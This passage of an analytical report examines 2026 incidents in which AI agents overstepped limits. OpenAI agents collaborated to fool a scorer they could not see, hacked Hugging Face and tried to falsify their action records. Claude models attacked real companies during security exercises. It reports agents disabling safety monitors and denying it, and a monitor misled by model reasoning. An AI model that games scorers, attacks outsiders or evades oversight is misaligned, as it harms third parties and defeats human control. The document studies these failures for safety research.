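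These agents couldn't see a score while they worked. They inferred a scorer from a published paper, gave it a feature the real one lacked, and worked to satisfy that imagined scorer. An observation-based goal doesn't fit this well, since they weren't trying to produce a reading for themselves. A model-based goal seems to fit better, with the verdict of a scorer they couldn't observe as the latent variable. Model-based goals, the only kind that could refer to Ana's money in the earlier example, can evidently also refer to a scorer that exists only in the agent's model.

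Holding back the flag made some sense, because submitting ended a run. An agent that doubted the flag lost little by waiting, as long as it submitted something before its budget ran out. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent could test its proximal and distal hypotheses about reward with little loss, but here an agent could test its idea of the scorer only by giving up its run. METR did not look closely at what agents finally submitted. Many of the runs stopped abruptly on July 12, probably because of something external, and nobody knows how many of those agents would have submitted the computed flag anyway.

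### Why they attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI first said, on July 21, that the models had gone to Hugging Face to get solutions to the test. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* points out how much the story had changed by late August, when the models' aim was said to be hiding a cheat they already had.

METR used AI to label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

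| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the main reason was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. These reasons overlap, because a record of another agent's run might also show how the scorer worked. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online as a main reason. METR's account is more convincing for the agents that had already decided their task was impossible, since they had little reason to expect a solution to exist.

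### Score, persistence or peers

Nearly everything the agents worked on after the first day fits a goal about the score. An honest agent would also have held back a computed flag, since computing it wasn't the task, but it would not have spent the following days trying to disguise how it got the flag. The agents wanted to falsify the actions in their records but showed no interest in hiding their reasoning, where they described the cheating openly. An agent that wanted to deceive people would have had good reason to hide both. METR isn't sure why the agents left their reasoning visible, but suggests that training may have taught them not to worry about scorers reading it, because OpenAI tries not to train on it.

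Some agents also explicitly weighed the risks to their own score. One dropped an experiment on the scorer minutes before submitting, because it thought the experiment would help in less than 5 percent of cases and had perhaps a 20 percent chance of ruining the agent's result.

This explanation doesn't easily account for other agents, which went ahead with such experiments. They volunteered to take actions that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn something. One with a very large budget left hesitated until its peers urged it on, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If its chance of passing really was zero, it had nothing to lose, but a goal about its own score still gave it no reason to make the sacrifice.

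An agent would have a reason to sacrifice its own score if its goal were about everyone's scores. Suppose it has a 2 percent chance of passing, and giving that up to run an experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. If it counts only its own score, it keeps its 2 percent chance. If it adds up all the scores, it gives up an expected 0.02 passes to gain three. Recruiters on the board made roughly this argument, telling one reluctant agent that the information would save hundreds. Most of the agents were also copies of one model, so they may not have distinguished "my score" from "our score."

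OpenAI says the agents didn't stop because they were persistent. Its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and agents given longer to reason were more likely to end up on the board. The same persistence appeared in training, on tasks where agents weren't obviously thinking about a scorer. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent in May that needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself extra access to the machine and changed the time from there, and training rewarded it.

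On the first evening, many agents on the board were helping each other find valid solutions. By July 10, most messages were about tricking the scorer. Persistence can explain the long hours but not this change, because a faked exploit brings nobody closer to a real one. Persistence could explain both if the agents understood their task as "get a pass". The instructions may have encouraged that reading by listing which routes would fail.

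A disposition to help peers explains much of the rest. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and METR saw no sign that any of them tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. OpenAI trains its models to divide tasks among several agents using a collaboration tool, and believes this behavior spread to settings without the tool. Helping may therefore have been more a habit than a goal. But a habit of helping doesn't by itself explain why the agents mostly helped each other cheat.

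One agent gave several of these reasons at once when it decided to continue the attack: "task impossible, peers doing it". A goal of passing, either for oneself or for the group, seems to explain the most, and the work on disguising the flag is hard to explain without it. But the 1,200 agents may not all have had the same goal. Some seem to have changed theirs after reading the board, and one wrote "We've diverged" about its original task.

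### What they knew about third parties

These agents knew that Hugging Face was real and outside their task, whereas the models in Anthropic's incidents mistook real systems for simulated ones. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. Even so, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it.

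A few agents refused to join the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical". Others took part but set limits. An agent that had found a way to email the owner of a private dataset asked the board for permission first. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first one obeyed. The group ruled out a polite email in the middle of a break-in, which suggests that the agents had some concern for outsiders, though they seldom acted on it.

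One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and carried on. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening. None did, in some cases because they didn't see it as their task or saw no way to do it.

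Agents can thus refer correctly to a company, know that it hasn't agreed to anything and describe the harm, while their goal is still about something else. The clerk with a bonus for closed tickets was an imagined example of this, but this incident involved a real third party.

OpenAI has also reported related behavior on its systems. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. In October, one agent switched off security alerts during a coding job and another removed its monitor and then denied it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI hasn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or avoiding oversight.

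### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose the period that METR could investigate, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. This excluded the training runs in which agents had used message boards since May, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when it decided on some of the wording.

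The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the analysis. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that a plainly malicious act was deceptive. METR can't rule out that it lied. The figures in the table of reasons come from this kind of analysis, and METR had no time to check them in detail.

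Even a perfect reading of the reasoning would leave some doubt, because models can omit things from it. When Hu and colleagues forbade hacking, some of their models kept hacking but stopped mentioning it. METR's finding that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving humans is therefore weaker evidence than the many passages in which agents plan to deceive the scorer.

The sample is also one-sided because it includes only agents that used the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 were at most 6 percent of them. The others may have failed quietly, reported that their task was impossible or never found the board, but the investigation can't show which.

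METR had agreed not to examine how training produced the behavior. OpenAI did examine this, and reported that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training rewarded some of this probing. These findings are OpenAI's account of its own model. Rewarding the probing would strengthen a habit of probing as well as a goal about the score.

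### What a case can show

The agents' unplanned false belief about the scorer makes the case unusually informative. If they had known that OpenAI checked only the flag, they could have submitted it on the first evening, and the result would have looked like ordinary answer copying. Because they were wrong, the case separates what they worked on from what determined their score, much as Pietroski's red flag separates the color red from safety. A case report can reveal behavior that no researcher would have thought to stage, and none of the controlled experiments described earlier included an imaginary check or left hundreds of agents together for days.

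An incident report can't show what would have happened if one thing had been different. OpenAI later made one such comparison by testing how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt of the public ChatGPT. The weights alone evidently don't determine how an agent behaves. But OpenAI reports the combined effect of the harness and prompt, and a lower rate could mean a different goal or the same goal under clearer rules.

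A more direct experiment would give agents the impossible tasks again, with a message board, and truthfully tell them that the scorer checks only the flag. An agent that cared only about its own score would submit the computed flag at once. One that was still trying to do the assigned task would keep looking for a real exploit, or report that there wasn't one. One that wanted to help its peers would post what it had learned about the scorer before submitting. Researchers could run this on other models, but not easily on the one that led the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access.

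## Incident reports: real systems taken for simulated ones

In 2026, Claude models also broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, they mostly described those systems in their reasoning as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents on July 30. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January, and published an assessment of why the models had behaved this way.

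All four models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside supplier, Irregular. According to the prompts, each model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines online. The prompts didn't specify which systems a model could attack, and the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products.

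| Model | Why it looked further | What it did to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't get the flag from the fictional target | Broke into a company with almost the same name and took user data; in one run it also deleted an account | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was seeking a way into the fictional target | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
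| An internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's systems and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had made its own target unreachable by accident | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |

The endings for Opus 4.7 and the details of its attack come from the run that Anthropic studied most closely.

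### A company with the same name

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found the website of a real business. In its reasoning, it described the site and its 433 users as real. It attacked anyway, arguing that the name matched and that it could reach the site from the exercise.

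Opus 4.7 understood what it had found but was wrong about which company its instructions referred to. On the externalist view of names, the name in the task traced back to whoever invented the fictional company, and the real business was not part of that chain. The refund assistant would make the same mistake if it paid a different Ana while knowing that she was a real person.

Anthropic's researchers paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model. In 89 percent of its answers it said that the company was real, and in 75 percent that it had authorization. When they asked what system it was attacking, it gave, on average, a 47 percent probability that the system belonged to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, 27 percent that it was built for the exercise, and 25 percent that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. The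 model questioned ownership or authorization without prompting in only 1.5 percent of reruns. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

The researchers then edited the transcript, let the model continue from the edited version many times, and had another model judge what it did.

| What the researchers added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
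|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

With the notice, nearly all the remaining actions only read pages or data. More proof that the company was real made no difference, presumably because the model already accepted that. The problem was that it didn't doubt it had permission. This weakness may persist. In its system card for the newer Mythos 5.1, a document describing the model's behavior and risks, Anthropic reports that the model accepts claims of authorization it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, although it is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints.

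### From false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to a "false belief" that everything the models could reach was part of the exercise. It considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The forum post *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* responded that people need to think more carefully about what a model believes when it engages in motivated reasoning.

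By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed two alignment failures as causes: motivated reasoning and recklessness. The September assessment keeps both but calls the first biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions. A reckless model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

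A false belief is still a reasonable explanation of how the runs began. Exercises often contain realistic details, and models train largely in simulations. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 environments a model has encountered were simulated, and it now sees something 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The probability that it is on the real internet is only about 2 percent. Three independent observations of this kind raise it to about 89 percent. So a careful agent could still believe it was in a simulation after the first few clues, but it shouldn't after seeing hundreds.

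### The same evidence in and out of context

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was in fact the year. When security companies' scanners installed the software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the simulation.

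Anthropic showed each command output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5's reasoning had clearly treated only 1 percent as such evidence. It had described 72 percent as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27 percent were real.

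This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The separate copies hadn't read a prompt saying that everything was simulated, which is a legitimate reason to interpret the same output differently. They were also answering a direct question, whereas the 1 percent figure includes only what the model mentioned without being asked.

The model's answers during the run are more convincing evidence, because its prompt stayed the same throughout. Shortly after it committed to publishing the software, about 88 percent of its answers to inserted questions acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250, the share had fallen to about 15 percent. It was close to zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400, although by then the model had seen far more evidence that the internet was real.

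It also acknowledged possible harm more often in answers that the researchers described as private notes (27 percent) than in ordinary answers (13 percent). In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was a real outside system at 5 percent. When asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent at most. Across all the cases where it had admitted some chance of harm and was then challenged in this way, it insisted in 56 percent that everything was simulated, and it stopped or limited its actions in 7 percent.

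Anthropic also used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. Its descriptions can include made-up details, so Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express.

Ring and Orseau's agents used a delusion box to change their readings, whereas Mythos 5 interpreted unaltered readings in a way that let it continue. A model-based goal does not protect against this, because it depends on the accuracy of the agent's model.

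The same reasoning also misled a monitor model that Anthropic tested for reviewing transcripts after a run. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the messages, actions and results, it flagged about half.

### What stopped Mythos 5

A false belief does not seem to fully explain the model's behavior. The researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing, and added technical signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent, much as before. If both figures cover the same replays, it wrote that the target might be real and went ahead anyway in at least a third of them, and in one case it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

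The signs had less effect when researchers asked about consequences. Across replays from this point in the run and an earlier one, Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible impact on real people or systems in 17 percent of those with signs of reality, compared with 10 percent of those without them. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this small increase may be due to chance.

An unambiguous notice worked better: when a line in the output described the address as a "live host on the public internet" and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route. In 22 percent of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. Anthropic considers it a positive sign that the model avoided targets it knew were real. That may be right, but the notice also implied that the host wasn't part of the exercise, and an agent that cared only about the flag might have abandoned the host for that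 reason.

Another experiment suggests that the model was partly continuing what it had been doing. Researchers inserted a user message limiting the exercise to the systems named in the task. Without the message, Mythos 5 never stopped. When the message was the last thing it read, it stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays. That rate fell to 55, 45 and 40 percent when one, two or three turns of its own activity followed the message. A long record of attacking may encourage more attacks, whatever the model believes.

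### The model that stopped

After its target shut down, the internal research model used roughly 50,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) to test whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Separate copies of the model classified 66 percent of its evidence as pointing to the real internet, while its own reasoning had classified only 31 percent that way. The model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75 percent of replays of this period.

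The model later recognised a real company's name, decided that the company was out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as tentative evidence that more advanced models respond more appropriately, but replays from the same point make chance seem a more likely explanation.

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model stood down within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
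| A fictitious company name, or other details that looked fake | 0% |
| Its reasoning begins by saying that the target is real | 100% |
| Its reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Its reasoning begins by saying that the internet is simulated | 0% |

The neutral opening served as a control, since inserting any text might interrupt the model's momentum. It raised the rate only to 14 percent, so most of the effect of the "real" opening probably came from its content. A firm statement that the target was real stopped this model, whereas Mythos 5 often continued after saying that its target might be real.

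Even with a low stopping rate in each replay, the model might eventually have stopped. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have about a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions depended heavily on earlier ones, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

In replays where the evidence showed unambiguously that the systems were on the real internet, the model never tried to attack them. It always continued the task by looking for other targets that might be simulated. An agent that keeps searching this way may eventually mistake a real target for a simulated one.

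### Permission to quit

The researchers also changed the research model's instructions to let it end the run without penalty if it believed that a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. To do so, it had to use a command and give a valid reason. The model quit within four turns in every replay that started from the point where its target shut down, and within ten turns in 40 percent of those that started from the point where it had considered whether the internet was real.

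The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit without any such change. It used a command for ending the task, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. The model tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic is less worried about this incident partly because the model tried to quit. But in 87 percent of the passages in its reasoning, the model described its attacks as aimed at systems in the exercise, and it didn't ask in any of them whether it had permission.

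Quitting isn't clear evidence of concern for outsiders, because an agent that wants a good score also has little reason to continue an impossible task if it can leave without penalty. But the result counts against the idea that the research model was determined to get the flag no matter what, and it suggests that a working exit could have prevented some of the harm.

### How well the explanations fit

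A false belief best explains the research model's behavior, since a firm statement that its target was real made it stop. Opus 4.7 also had a false belief, but about permission. Mythos 5 is the hardest to excuse because it became more certain that it was in a simulation as evidence to the contrary accumulated, and because in replays it often continued even when it acknowledged some doubt. Continuing despite doubt can fairly be called reckless, as can Opus 4.7's failure to check whether it had permission when it saw a 25 percent chance that its target belonged to an unrelated company.

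The term "biased reasoning" describes the pattern more than its cause. A model might distort evidence to protect its chance of getting the flag, or its earlier statements might make similar ones more likely. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Reminders lost their effect after a few turns, which suggests that the influence of earlier statements is part of the explanation. That influence is less able to explain why the model's answers changed when it thought they were private.

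Training may have contributed. In about 0.025 percent of its reinforcement-learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. In one episode, it used a colleague's credit card because it correctly believed it was in a sandbox. This habit is dangerous if the model can't reliably recognise the real internet.

Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 with some early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released a version without them, partly because employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers continued training from the same midpoint with a broader set of alignment exercises. The new version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), and the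 released model averaged about 4.1.

All of this is Anthropic's account of its own models, and Anthropic relied heavily on other models to classify the results. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees, but does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's October report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was a separate and fairly light review that drew only on Anthropic's August risk report.

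### Real website, supposedly fictional people

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also involved Mythos 5, but there the internet access was intentional. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise in July 2026. In ten of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used invented identities to try to pressure a real developer to accept malicious code. The developer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

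According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model wrote that GitHub, the site where it contacted the developer, was "genuinely real". The model still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. An agent can therefore be right about a website and wrong about the people who use it. AISI, however, says it can't yet tell how far the model believed the scenario was fictional.

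Some of the exercises had a faulty prompt that led agents to think there was no permitted solution. That can't be the full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### Newer models and the problem of recognising a test

Anthropic gave newer models the original transcripts, each cut off just before a harmful decision, and sampled one turn.

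| Model taking the next turn | Did not proceed: Mythos 5's run | Did not proceed: research model's run | Did not proceed: Opus 4.7's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model from the original incident | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | About 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 85% | About 75% | About 82% |

Mythos 5.1 did consistently better than the original models, while Opus 5 did no better in the research model's run. But having a model continue from another model's actions for one turn is a poor substitute for a complete run, so Anthropic also built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce.

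Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76 percent of the runs where it did severe harm. In the other 24 percent, it considered the infrastructure real but the people bots or actors, as it apparently did at AISI. It never took a severely harmful action after stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions only after saying that the environment was simulated.

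The models were right about that. A model that recognises a simulation and attacks it may still leave real people alone, so the 31 and 33 percent figures don't directly predict how often the newer models would harm anyone. A more convincing simulation would help, but language models wrote the messages from its simulated people, and the messages sometimes sounded machine-written.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* found the opposite relationship between stated belief and bad behavior. Claude Opus 4, managing email at a fictional company, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it said the situation was a test.

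These results are compatible if "this isn't real" can have different implications in different settings. In a capture-the-flag exercise, it can imply that an attack is permitted and hurts nobody, while in the blackmail scenario it can imply that someone is checking whether the model behaves ethically. The blackmail study also sorted runs by what the model wrote, so something else could have caused both its statements and its choice. The replays in which researchers wrote the opening of the research model's reasoning are better evidence that a stated belief can change what a model does.

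Researchers may also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested if they look only at what it writes. According to Failure-First's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, probes of the model's internal activity found awareness of being evaluated in 7.6 percent of the turns in an audit. That figure does not measure how often the awareness changed the model's behavior. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) recommended deeper investigation of such awareness.

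### Whether concern can depend on a belief

Concern about people normally depends on believing that they exist. Someone who shoots characters in a video game isn't being cruel, and an assistant that leaves Mei Davis, the simulated customer in *τ-bench*, without her refund hasn't deprived anyone of money. The designers of Armstrong's virtual AI meant it to care only about a simulated patient, but they never intended to connect it to anyone else. An agent that may meet real people also needs a sensible way to act when it isn't sure whether someone is real.

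Suppose an agent values the flag at 1 and counts harm to a real company as a loss of 50. If it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the company is real, attacking has an expected value of −1.5, so it should stop. At 1 percent, the expected value is 0.5, so it should attack. Persuading itself to lower its estimate from 5 percent to 1 percent, much as Mythos 5 did when questioned, would change its decision without changing how much it cared about the harm.

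But an agent with these values should usually check first. If a reliable check lowered the payoff by 0.1, checking and then attacking only a simulated target would be worth 0.85 at the higher probability and 0.89 at the lower one, which is better than either attacking without checking or giving up. Hibbard's agent keeps its sensor accurate because it needs the information, and an agent that cared about people would likewise have reason to find out whether they were real. The research model at least ran tests, though it misread the results. Mythos 5 never tested the question systematically, and this is better evidence that the answer mattered little to it than anything it said about simulations.

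The same uncertainty affects the shop's trial in which the payment always fails. An assistant that forges the row there may be willing to leave Ana without her money, or may have recognised that no customer was waiting for a payment. An assistant that behaves well in the trial could still cheat Ana later if it mistook her for a test customer.

The shop can reduce this risk by giving the assistant rules that apply whether or not a customer is real. In August, Anthropic advised people who run security tests to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that finds a working connection can conclude that the statement about access is false, or that the connection is simulated, but neither conclusion permits it to ignore an instruction not to use the internet. Likewise, the shop could give Ana some protection by telling the assistant never to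 mark a refund as paid without a payment, even if it believes the customer is simulated.
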